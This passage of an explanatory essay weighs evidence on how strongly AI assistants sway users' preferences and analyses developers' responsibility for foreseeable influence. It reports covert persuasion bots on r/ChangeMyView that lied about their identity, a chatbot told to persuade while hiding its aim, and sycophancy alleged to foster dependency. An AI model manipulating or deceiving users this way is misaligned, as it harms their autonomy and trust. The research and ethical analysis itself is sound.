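The longest follow-up covers a year. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, contacted people who had taken part in a five-week experiment in 2024, in which some used an AI daily for social and emotional conversations and the rest carried on as usual. Of the original 149 participants, 114 answered. The two groups didn't differ detectably in loneliness, dependence on AI or attitudes to it. With so few people, even differences of around 0.4 standard deviations could have been due to chance. Both groups had also been free to use AI during the year after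 the experiment, which could have hidden the effect of the five weeks.

People's original reasons for using AI predicted more. Those who said in 2024 that they used it at least partly for company or escape scored about half a point higher on a five-point scale of problematic use a year later. This is a correlation, and loneliness or stress might explain both their reasons for using AI and their later problematic use. But it suggests that months of use affect some people much more than others, so an average d would understate the effect on the people most at risk.

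Even a large trial lasting a few weeks would leave the long-run effect very uncertain. If d is 0.05 and Ruth talks to the assistant daily, her predicted shift after 20 conversations is 0.64 if k is 0.95, 0.91 if k is 0.99 and 1.00 if k is 1. Ordinary survey noise could hide the gap between the last two. After 1,000 conversations, or just under three years, the predicted shifts are 1, 5 and 50, the last of which is impossible. By then, the developer would also have replaced the underlying model several times, and the newer models might push her in a different direction.

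Researchers could estimate k more directly by asking a random half of regular users to stop for a month, then comparing their preferences with those of people who carried on. If the two groups diverged quickly, the assistant's influence would be the kind that fades without continued use. If they didn't, the influence might be lasting or might have been small to begin with, and researchers could tell which only by comparing users with people who had never used the assistant.

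## Whether AI influence is weak or nothing new

Some researchers would expect such an experiment to find little, because they think the effects seen in paid studies mostly disappear in ordinary life. Other sceptics accept that assistants influence people but see nothing new in it, since friends, teachers, advertisements and search engines do the same. Anyone who compares assistants to teachers or friends can't easily also claim that assistants have only a weak influence, because a teacher or friend can change what someone wants for the rest of their life.

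### Attention, rivals and habits

Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that AI's influence is weak. Simon accepts the experiments showing that chatbots can change minds, but calls this the "easy" part. Getting people's attention is harder, and the experiments avoid that problem by paying participants to have long conversations. The team that ran the largest persuasion experiments, co-led by the psychologist Ben Tappin, raised the same doubt, according to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025).

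The 2026 American midterm elections gave some idea of how hard it is to get voters' attention. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns using AI agents that can hold thousands of text conversations with voters in a day. But *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites one campaign's report that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. At that reply rate, a campaign that targeted 100,000 voters would get 1,700 replies. If the conversations changed the votes of three in every 100 people who replied, which is probably generous, the campaign would gain 51 votes.

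Cost is a smaller obstacle than reach. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that chatbots cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods.

People who do reply also hear from their families, the news and the other party. In *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, Simon adds that people find reasons to discount information they disagree with, and will probably do the same with what chatbots tell them.

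In *Don't panic yet*, Simon and Altay (2025) collect evidence that mass persuasion usually achieves little. An analysis of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising have an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In another study, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect. This suggests that hundreds of small pushes in one direction need not add up to a large one. Commercial advertising isn't much stronger, since spending 1% more on it typically raises sales by about 0.1%.

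People may also change their opinions without changing their behaviour. Simon and Altay point out that fact-checking reliably corrects false beliefs but barely affects how people feel about a candidate or intend to vote. One counterexample is the charity experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which an AI raised more money than professional fundraisers. Linch (2026) objects in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that these donations were fractions of a pound, so the result may not carry over to larger ones.

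### Evidence from outside the laboratory

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found limited systematic evidence that AI manipulation was widespread in the real world, or effective compared with human-written content. Only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media was AI-generated. One reason AI manipulation appears less effective in ordinary life than in experiments may be that being wrong has greater consequences outside a study, so people are slower to change their beliefs.

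The same review cites a real-world study, which estimated that complaints written with AI were nine percentage points more likely to win compensation than those people wrote themselves. The companies paying out had money at stake and no reason to please researchers. The review is mainly about deliberate manipulation, so it contains little evidence on how ordinary answers affect people's preferences.

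Tadepalli goes further and finds no sign of effective AI persuasion in politics. OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations using its models, from 2024, described five operations, none of which drew much engagement from real audiences. In the 2026 midterms, Republicans bought about 90% of the AI-generated advertising, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. The polling evidence is weak because polls miss for many reasons and an AI-generated advert is not a conversation.

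*Taming toxic talk* (Foote, Kumar et al., 2026) is more informative because it reports a field experiment that measured what people did after talking to a chatbot. Between August 2023 and April 2024, the researchers contacted people whose comments had been removed from seven Reddit communities for toxicity. About 12% responded, and 893 took part. Some talked to a chatbot that told stories, appealed to the community's norms or encouraged reflection, while a control group agreed to take part but had no conversation.

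Many participants engaged in good faith, and 21% reflected somewhat on their own behaviour. There was also some hostility in 21% of the conversations. Over the following month, no version of the chatbot made a statistically significant difference to how toxic people's comments were.

This is good evidence that a thoughtful conversation doesn't necessarily change behaviour, but the models are now very old, and many conversations were short or superficial. Most people who post extremely toxic comments do so only occasionally, so a month may be too short to reveal a modest change. The users also hadn't asked for help with the habit the chatbots were meant to break.

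Linch describes a very different result from the same website. Researchers in Zurich covertly used GPT-4o to post on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. The model's accounts seem to have ranked in the 98th percentile of real users for changing minds. The researchers dropped the study after a public backlash. Because the bots lied freely, with one posing as a rape victim, we can't infer from the result how persuasive an honest assistant would be. The two studies also measured different outcomes. Still, the contrast suggests that influence outside the laboratory depends heavily on whether people came looking for another view.

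### Voters in three countries

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion during real election campaigns. Before the 2024 US presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers told the AI to stay polite and factual and to fit its arguments to each person's political preferences. They ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs.

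Lin and colleagues report that conversations with AI affected candidate preference more than video adverts typically do. In the United States, the conversations raised support for the AI's candidate by about 2–3 points out of 100, according to Vargiu and Nai (2025), *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. The AI was better at winning over opponents of its candidate than at strengthening existing support, and it was more persuasive when it discussed policy rather than personality. Across countries and models, its claims were less accurate when it argued for right-leaning candidates.

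About a third of the 2–3 point effect, or 0.7 to 1 point, remained a month later. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choices at less than one percentage point. The scales differ, so the comparison is rough, but the lasting effect of the conversations looks roughly similar to that of ordinary campaigning. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, which may have made some more guarded and others more receptive.

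The Massachusetts result is the most relevant to everyday advice. The shift there reached double digits, at least three times the effect on the presidential race. Most Americans had firm views on Trump long before 2024, but probably few had thought much about how to regulate psychedelics. The two experiments differed in other ways, but we would expect this gap if conversations influence people most when their views are still forming.

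### People who come asking

Most of the sceptics' evidence concerns campaigns trying to reach people who don't want to hear from them. Users of an assistant start the conversation themselves, even about politics. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) surveyed 2,499 adults around the time of the 2024 general election and found that 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, had used conversational AI to find political information.

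Tadepalli dismisses the experiments as "easy-mode persuasion" because participants volunteer their attention, probably don't hold their views very strongly and trust the AI by default, while the AI can write long, coherent paragraphs. But all of this is also true when Ruth asks her assistant where to live, so the experiments are a fairly good model of asking for advice, even though they are a poor model of a campaign. The main difference is that nobody has told Ruth's assistant to persuade her, which should reduce its influence but not necessarily eliminate it.

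A change in attitude also leads to action more easily for Ruth. To act on a new attitude, someone who posts insults has to break a habit, and a voter has to turn out on the day. Ruth is going to move anyway, so a small change in her ranking can be enough to change which home she rents.

The objection that AI influence is weak is much stronger for deep convictions. *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025) describes an experiment in which 29% of participants abandoned an inaccurate belief for a more accurate one after a short conversation with GPT-4o. Goel doubts that attitudes rooted in identity or values would change so easily. Evidence might persuade someone that immigrants don't commit more crimes than citizens, yet leave them thinking there is too much immigration.

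A common reply to sceptics is that a small shift matters if it affects many people in the same way. Suppose a million people ask an assistant which of two cities to move to, and its lean changes 1% of their decisions in favour of one city. Ten thousand more people then move there, enough to affect rents. A political campaign with an effect this small usually faces a rival pushing back, but a lean that nobody has noticed may go unopposed. The reply works only if the shifts mostly go the same way, and so far there is better evidence of leans in advice than of leans in what people end up wanting.

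This objection doesn't refute the argument that influence is unavoidable, because that argument doesn't depend on how large the influence is. The objection does give good reason to doubt that an assistant will soon persuade millions of people to abandon their political views. For decisions like Ruth's, the effect could be small or large, and evidence from elections can't show which.

### Friends, books and search engines

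The other objection is that an assistant does nothing to Ruth that her sister, a guidebook or an estate agent couldn't do. The argument that influence is unavoidable itself began with cafeterias. Researchers were also studying this kind of influence before ChatGPT existed. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, from 2022, includes an experiment with 1,138 American voters on how persuasive voice assistants are.

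Goel's experiment also supports this objection. Everyone talked to the same model, but some thought it was a human expert, some ChatGPT and some a layperson. People changed their beliefs more when they thought the source was an expert, but not when they thought it was ChatGPT. At least in that setting, people gave an AI no special authority, and its arguments probably accounted for most of the change in their beliefs.

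The table compares assistants with the older source that seems closest in each respect.

| Feature | Closest older source | How an assistant differs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scale | Television or a search engine | Very little |
| Same lean for many users | A textbook or newspaper | The wording varies, so a shared lean is harder to notice |
| Tailoring to one person | A friend or doctor | One source can do it for millions of people |
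| Constant availability | A search engine | It also discusses the results |
| Accountability | A newspaper | A company is responsible, but outsiders see few of the replies |
| Visible interests | An advertisement or a relative | Users often can't tell what the developer gains |

Scale and availability are differences of degree. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. That audience is enormous, but there have been others as large.

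An assistant's influence is correlated across users, but so is the influence of human advisers, so the difference is one of degree. Suppose 10,000 advisers each lean by about 2 points towards one city or the other, independently and at random. Across all their clients, the leans nearly cancel, leaving a typical average of 2/√10,000, or 0.02 points. A single assistant with a 2-point lean would shift the average by the full 2 points, a hundred times as much. But human advisers read the same newspapers and share prejudices. If the correlation between any two advisers' leans is only 0.1, the typical average lean is about 2 × √0.1, or 0.63 points, and the assistant's lean is about three times as large.

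Assistants differ in kind from earlier influences most clearly in combining reach with tailoring. A guidebook gives many readers the same text, while a friend adapts to Ruth but advises few others. Social media feeds also reach many people and adapt to each, but they mostly select things other people have made, while an assistant writes its own replies and responds to objections. Anyone can buy a newspaper and judge its slant, but Ruth sees only her own conversations with an assistant. Simon and Altay argue that news sources have strong reasons not to mislead, because competitors would expose them. That pressure is weaker when outsiders can't see most of what a source tells people.

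In another respect, assistants are easier to check than people. A researcher can ask an assistant Ruth's question a thousand times, vary one detail and measure how the advice changes, which would be impossible with her sister.

Hidden interests are a more familiar problem. A financial adviser can also earn a hidden commission, so assistants differ here only in degree. Ruth knows that her sister wants her nearby and can allow for that, but she may not know whether a property company pays the assistant's developer. Bengio and colleagues report that many companies have begun placing sponsored content in chatbot conversations.

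People already judge and regulate older kinds of influence, so assistants would still be open to criticism even if their influence differed only in degree. Many countries require advertisers to label their adverts and financial advisers to disclose conflicts of interest. Parents complain about teachers who press their politics on pupils. If an assistant is like a financial adviser, that is a reason to hold its developer to an adviser's standards.

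The objection is right that it would be unfair to demand a neutrality from assistants that no human adviser achieves. But anyone who makes it concedes that influence is unavoidable, and rebuts only the suggestion that this is peculiar to AI. If Ruth would otherwise have used an estate agent on commission, the assistant might even leave her with less influence to worry about.

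## Responsibility for influence that can be foreseen

A developer may have no wish to steer users and still know, from its own tests, which way its assistant pushes them. Suppose it has the assistant discuss pay first when people ask where to live, because users find those answers easy to follow. It then runs a randomised test on people choosing between Ruth's three cities. Among people who get the usual answer, 46% pick the capital, compared with 40% of those who get an equally accurate version that sets out pay, rent and family side by side. Nobody at the company cares where anyone lives, so the developer could keep any promise to be neutral in its aims. But it now knows that if it keeps the usual answer, about six more people in every hundred will choose the capital than if it switched to the other version.

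### Intending an effect and foreseeing it

People intend an effect if they act in order to bring it about, and merely foresee it if they expect it but act for some other reason. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) start by asking whether the person would still have acted if it had made no difference to the outcome. Suppose a developer's assistant phrases an answer for clarity, and the phrasing affects where people move. The developer would keep the phrasing even without that effect, so it doesn't intend the effect. If it used the phrasing only because a property company in the capital paid for results, it would drop the phrasing once it stopped working, so it would intend the effect. This test fails for a developer that wants both the clarity and the money, since either would be reason enough to keep the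 phrasing. The full definition therefore considers such aims together and counts both as intended.

Philosophers have long debated how much the difference matters. According to the doctrine of double effect, which philosophers trace to Thomas Aquinas, people may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect of doing good even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that good. In the standard example, one bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's morale, and another hits a military target knowing that just as many civilians will die nearby. Under the doctrine, the first bombing is wrong, but the second may be permissible.

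The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* quotes a 1949 version of the doctrine with four conditions. The act must be good or at least neutral in itself, the person must intend only the good effect, the bad effect must not be the means to the good one, and there must be a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect. The developer meets the first three, since it only wants clear answers, and sending people to the capital doesn't make an answer clearer. Whether it meets the fourth depends on what those six people lose and how much clearer the usual answer is.

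The encyclopedia suggests that people must also try to minimise the harm they foresee and consider less harmful alternatives. The philosopher Michael Walzer argued that they must even accept some extra risk or give up some benefit to reduce that harm. A developer that has the side-by-side version ready and doesn't bother to switch would fail this condition. The doctrine therefore excuses less than people often assume. For example, a doctor who wants only to relieve pain still may not treat kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine.

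Some critics, including many consequentialists, deny that the distinction between intended and foreseen effects matters morally. Others doubt that we can draw it reliably. Suppose the developer trains its assistant to help people decide quickly, and the assistant usually does this by making the capital look like the obvious choice. It is unclear whether the move towards the capital is a side effect of quick decisions or the means to them. Joshua Knobe also found that people are more likely to call an effect intentional if they disapprove of it. Someone who already thinks the developer behaved badly may conclude for that reason that it meant to fill the capital.

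Warren Quinn proposed a different distinction that seems more useful for assistants. He asked whether an agent harms people by deliberately involving them in something to further the agent's own purpose. A developer that keeps lonely users talking so that it can show them advertisements involves them in this way, even if it would prefer them not to be lonely. Quinn thought such involvement could be justified, but only by a larger benefit.

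### What a reasonable developer would have known

The law of negligence doesn't require anyone to have intended harm. Zipursky (2009), in *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause*, discusses the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs. To decide whether someone took reasonable care, it mainly considers how likely harm foreseeably was, how severe it would foreseeably be, and how burdensome it would have been to prevent. These factors come from a formula by the judge Learned Hand. Someone is careless if they fail to take a precaution whose burden B is less than the probability of harm P multiplied by the size of the loss L:

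B < P × L.

Suppose 10,000 people a year ask the assistant where to live, so the usual answer moves about 600 of them to the capital, and switching to the other version costs £20,000. If each of the 600 loses £500 on average, the expected loss is £300,000 and the developer should switch. But people who are easy to move are often nearly indifferent, as Ruth is between 5.9 and 5.7. If they lose only £20 each, the total is £12,000, and under the formula the developer need not switch. Some will be better off in the capital. The probability is easier to measure than the size of the loss, which is often a guess.

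An American court probably wouldn't compensate Ruth for living in a slightly worse city, since this part of the Restatement covers physical harm. But the Restatement's account of foresight is still a good moral standard. Zipursky explains that a person doesn't have to have foreseen the risk, as long as a reasonable person would have, and that reasonable care sometimes includes finding out what the risks are. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner make the same point about a doctor who was too lazy to read the warnings on a drug. A developer therefore can't avoid responsibility by cancelling the test.

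Foresight also limits responsibility. If a father hands his child a loaded gun and she drops it on someone's foot, the Restatement doesn't hold him liable for the injury, because what made his act careless was the danger that she would fire it. Likewise, if Ruth moves to the capital because of the phrasing and a cyclist knocks her down there, the developer isn't responsible for the accident.

In much graver cases, lawyers are now arguing over whether OpenAI could have foreseen harm. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight American state attorneys general filed in October. Their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. They also cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company manipulated users to build dependency, and argue that it should have known of the dangers. In a separate case about a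 mass shooting, OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

That defence concerns knowledge of one user, and it wouldn't help the developer in the example. The developer can't tell which people will change their minds, but it knows roughly how many will, and it can change the answer without knowing who they are.

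European law also covers some unintended effects. The AI Act prohibits certain manipulative techniques that have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain that the ban can apply even if no human intended the manipulation, for example because the system learned it from human feedback. They make an exception for incidental manipulation if the provider took appropriate steps to prevent and reduce significant harm. The ban also applies only to techniques that cause significant harm or are likely to, so an answer that opens with pay would almost certainly be legal.

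### Four conditions for responsibility

These standards suggest that a developer is responsible for an unintended effect on people's preferences if four conditions hold:

1. It predicted the effect, or would have with reasonable care.
2. It could have given another acceptable answer without that effect.
3. The cost of doing so was reasonable.
4. The user had not knowingly accepted the effect.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner combine the first three in a formula. Someone's degree of blame for a bad outcome, compared with a given alternative, is

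(P(outcome | what they did) − P(outcome | alternative)) × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N.

The first part counts as zero if the alternative makes the outcome more likely, and the extra cost is zero if the alternative costs less. The larger N is, the less cost matters. Suppose N is 100 and the outcome is that a particular user chooses the capital. If switching costs 10, the developer's degree of blame is 0.06 × 0.9, or 0.054. If switching costs 90, it is 0.006.

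Even the larger figure looks negligible, but the result changes if the outcome in question is that more than 43% of 10,000 users choose the capital. That outcome is practically certain with the usual answer and practically impossible with the other one, so the first part of the formula is almost 1. If the overall shift is bad, the developer can be almost wholly to blame for it, even though the developer probably made no difference to any given user.

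The formula omits the fourth condition. To accept the effect knowingly, Ruth would have to know which way the answer pushes her and be able to get a different answer. A sentence in the terms of service wouldn't be enough. But if she asks the assistant to talk her into going running, she has little reason to complain that it influenced her.

A developer that meets all four conditions owes people a reason for the effect, but it may have a good one. If more users choose the capital because they understand how well it pays, the developer is responsible for the shift but has done nothing wrong.

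### Why better prediction brings more responsibility

Before the test, the developer could fairly say that nobody knew how its assistant's phrasing affected users. If the developer later learns to predict how each user will react to each draft, it becomes responsible for effects on individuals that it could previously estimate only for users as a group.

Holding developers responsible only for the influence they foresee gives them an incentive not to look for it. A duty to find out counters this incentive, but it covers only tests whose cost is reasonable for the developer's scale. A £50,000 test costs a twentieth of a penny per user for a company with 100 million users, and £10 per user for one with 5,000. Large developers therefore have a much weaker excuse for ignorance than start-ups.

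Suppose the assistant can predict its influence during a conversation. It has three drafts for Ruth, all accurate and equally clear, and predicts that each would probably lead her to choose a different city. It has to send one, so it knowingly favors one city. If it picks a draft at random, it still knowingly sets the odds for each city.

The developer could keep the forecasts out of the decision, so that the assistant chooses drafts only for accuracy, relevance and completeness. This is worth doing because the assistant then can't choose a draft for its predicted effect on the user's preferences. But the developer can still measure how the rule changes people's preferences on average, and it has to decide whether to keep the rule.

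### Dividing the responsibility

Several parties can affect what Ruth reads and does, and they know different things.

| Party | What it usually knows | What it can change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Average effects, if it tests for them | Training and default phrasing |
| Deploying company | Its own instructions, customers and sales | Instructions, and which model it uses |
| User | Her own circumstances, but rarely the effect | Her questions, her other sources and the final decision |
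| Assistant | Possibly the likely effect on this user | The wording of one answer |

*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) notes that the formula for blame takes a set of beliefs as input without specifying whose. We can therefore apply it to each party using what that party knew or should have known. Suppose a lettings company builds a service on the assistant and tells it to keep answers under 50 words, which doubles the lean towards the capital. The developer may have had no way to foresee that, but the company could have tested for it. If the developer already knew that short answers lean further and kept quiet, it bears much of the responsibility.

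Shares of responsibility needn't add up to 100%. If the developer and the company could each easily have removed the assistant's whole bias, each is fully responsible for it. The opposite problem arises when nobody can fix the effect alone. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe fishermen who each expect the others to overfish, so that no one's restraint would save the stocks. Each bears little blame, though the group bears almost all of it. Ten developers whose assistants all favour the capital could be in the same position if rents there rise. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave open how to divide a group's blame among its members.

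Ruth is responsible for signing her lease, but not for failing to allow for an effect that nobody told her about. Whether the assistant can bear any responsibility depends on whether it has beliefs and makes choices in the relevant sense, which is disputed. Either way, it can't compensate her. Because shares of responsibility needn't add up to a fixed total, blaming the assistant wouldn't reduce what the companies owe.

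### A cap on influence

One proposed duty is to keep influence below a limit. Kanwal and Tran call this "bounded influence". Let θₜ be a person's preferences at step t, π the assistant's policy and π₀ a baseline policy. The influence at step t is the distance d between the person's expected preferences under the two policies:

Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀]).

The assistant must satisfy two limits, one at every step and one on the running total:

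Δ(t) ≤ δ_max for every t, and Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B.

Here B is a budget for influence, not the burden in Hand's formula. Suppose each step is a month, δ_max is 0.4 and B is 1.5, measured in points of one city's lead in Ruth's table. If the assistant shifts her preference by 0.2 and the shift lasts, it uses 0.2 of the budget every month. The total exceeds the budget in the eighth month, even if the assistant has no further effect on her.

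Kanwal and Tran intend the first limit to control the speed of change, but the formula caps the distance from the baseline, so a shift of 0.4 passes whether it takes a year or an afternoon. To control speed, the formula would have to compare each month's gap with the previous month's. Using expected preferences is another weakness. If an assistant is equally likely to push Ruth a long way towards the coast or the same distance away from it, the average doesn't move and the measured influence is zero.

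The verdict also depends heavily on the baseline. If the cap is 0.4, telling Ruth the correct figure for inland pay would exceed it when the baseline is no assistant or a human adviser who dwelt on her sister, but not when the baseline is a search engine. Kanwal and Tran accept that the baseline should vary with context, and suggest using a human tutor in education. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention fails when someone's preferences are already becoming harmful, as in addiction.

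A cap on influence therefore seems better as a warning than as a ban. If an assistant exceeds it, the developer should find out why, and may discover that people have learned something true.

### Telling people about the influence

Another proposed duty is disclosure. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has required chatbot providers to ensure people know they are talking to an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* tested whether such a label protects people from persuasion. GPT-5.6 Terra argued for one of 60 British policies, under instructions to persuade people without revealing that aim. It shifted opinions by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label, and the experiment ruled out any sizeable effect of the label. When a card also revealed the chatbot's aim and quoted its instructions, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

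The label probably failed because people already knew what it disclosed. In every group, at least 98% knew they had talked to an AI, and nearly 30% of those who saw no label falsely remembered one. The fuller card made people argue back more and rate the conversation as more manipulative. Because the card revealed the aim, the method and the instruction to hide the aim together, the experiment can't show which of these mattered. The effect may fade as people get used to such cards. Still, the card worked better than the e-book experiment's "Sponsored" labels, which had no clear effect.

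Because the developer in the example has no intent to persuade, it would have to disclose an effect, perhaps by telling users that answers like this one lead six more people in a hundred to choose the capital, and offering the other version. The experiment didn't test such a notice. Some readers might ignore it, and others might overcorrect and reject the capital. But the notice would at least let users accept the effect knowingly, which a label that only identifies the AI can't do.

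### The objection from paternalism

A duty to manage known effects seems to invite paternalism. To correct a lean towards the capital, the developer apparently needs a view on how many people should live there. A company that starts by correcting leans might go on to promote whichever city, diet or savings rate it thinks best for people. Kanwal and Tran's proposal doesn't remove this worry, since they acknowledge that someone must decide which preference changes count as improvements.

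The usual reply is that ignoring a known effect is also a choice. A developer that keeps its usual answer knowingly chooses 46% over 40%. The reply is correct, but it shows only that the developer can't avoid responsibility by changing nothing. It doesn't entitle the developer to pick the answer that leads to its favourite city, just as the fact that some influence is unavoidable doesn't justify steering people towards what someone else thinks is good for them.

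Often the developer can act without any view about where people should live. It can investigate why the usual answer has its effect. If people overlook rent because pay comes first, the side-by-side version corrects an oversight that most of them would want corrected. The developer could also let users choose which consideration to see first. If two versions are equally complete and still produce different results, it could alternate them, which would send about 43% of people to the capital. Each option still requires judgment, including about what counts as complete.

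Other cases require the developer to judge which outcomes are better. If one way of phrasing a reply makes suicidal users less likely to seek help, few people would want the developer to ignore that. The objection is strongest for matters such as diet, saving or leaving a partner, where the effects are serious and reasonable people disagree about what is best. A developer shouldn't settle those questions privately for millions of users. If it publishes the effects it has found and the rule it used to choose between them, people who disagree can at least see what they are objecting to.
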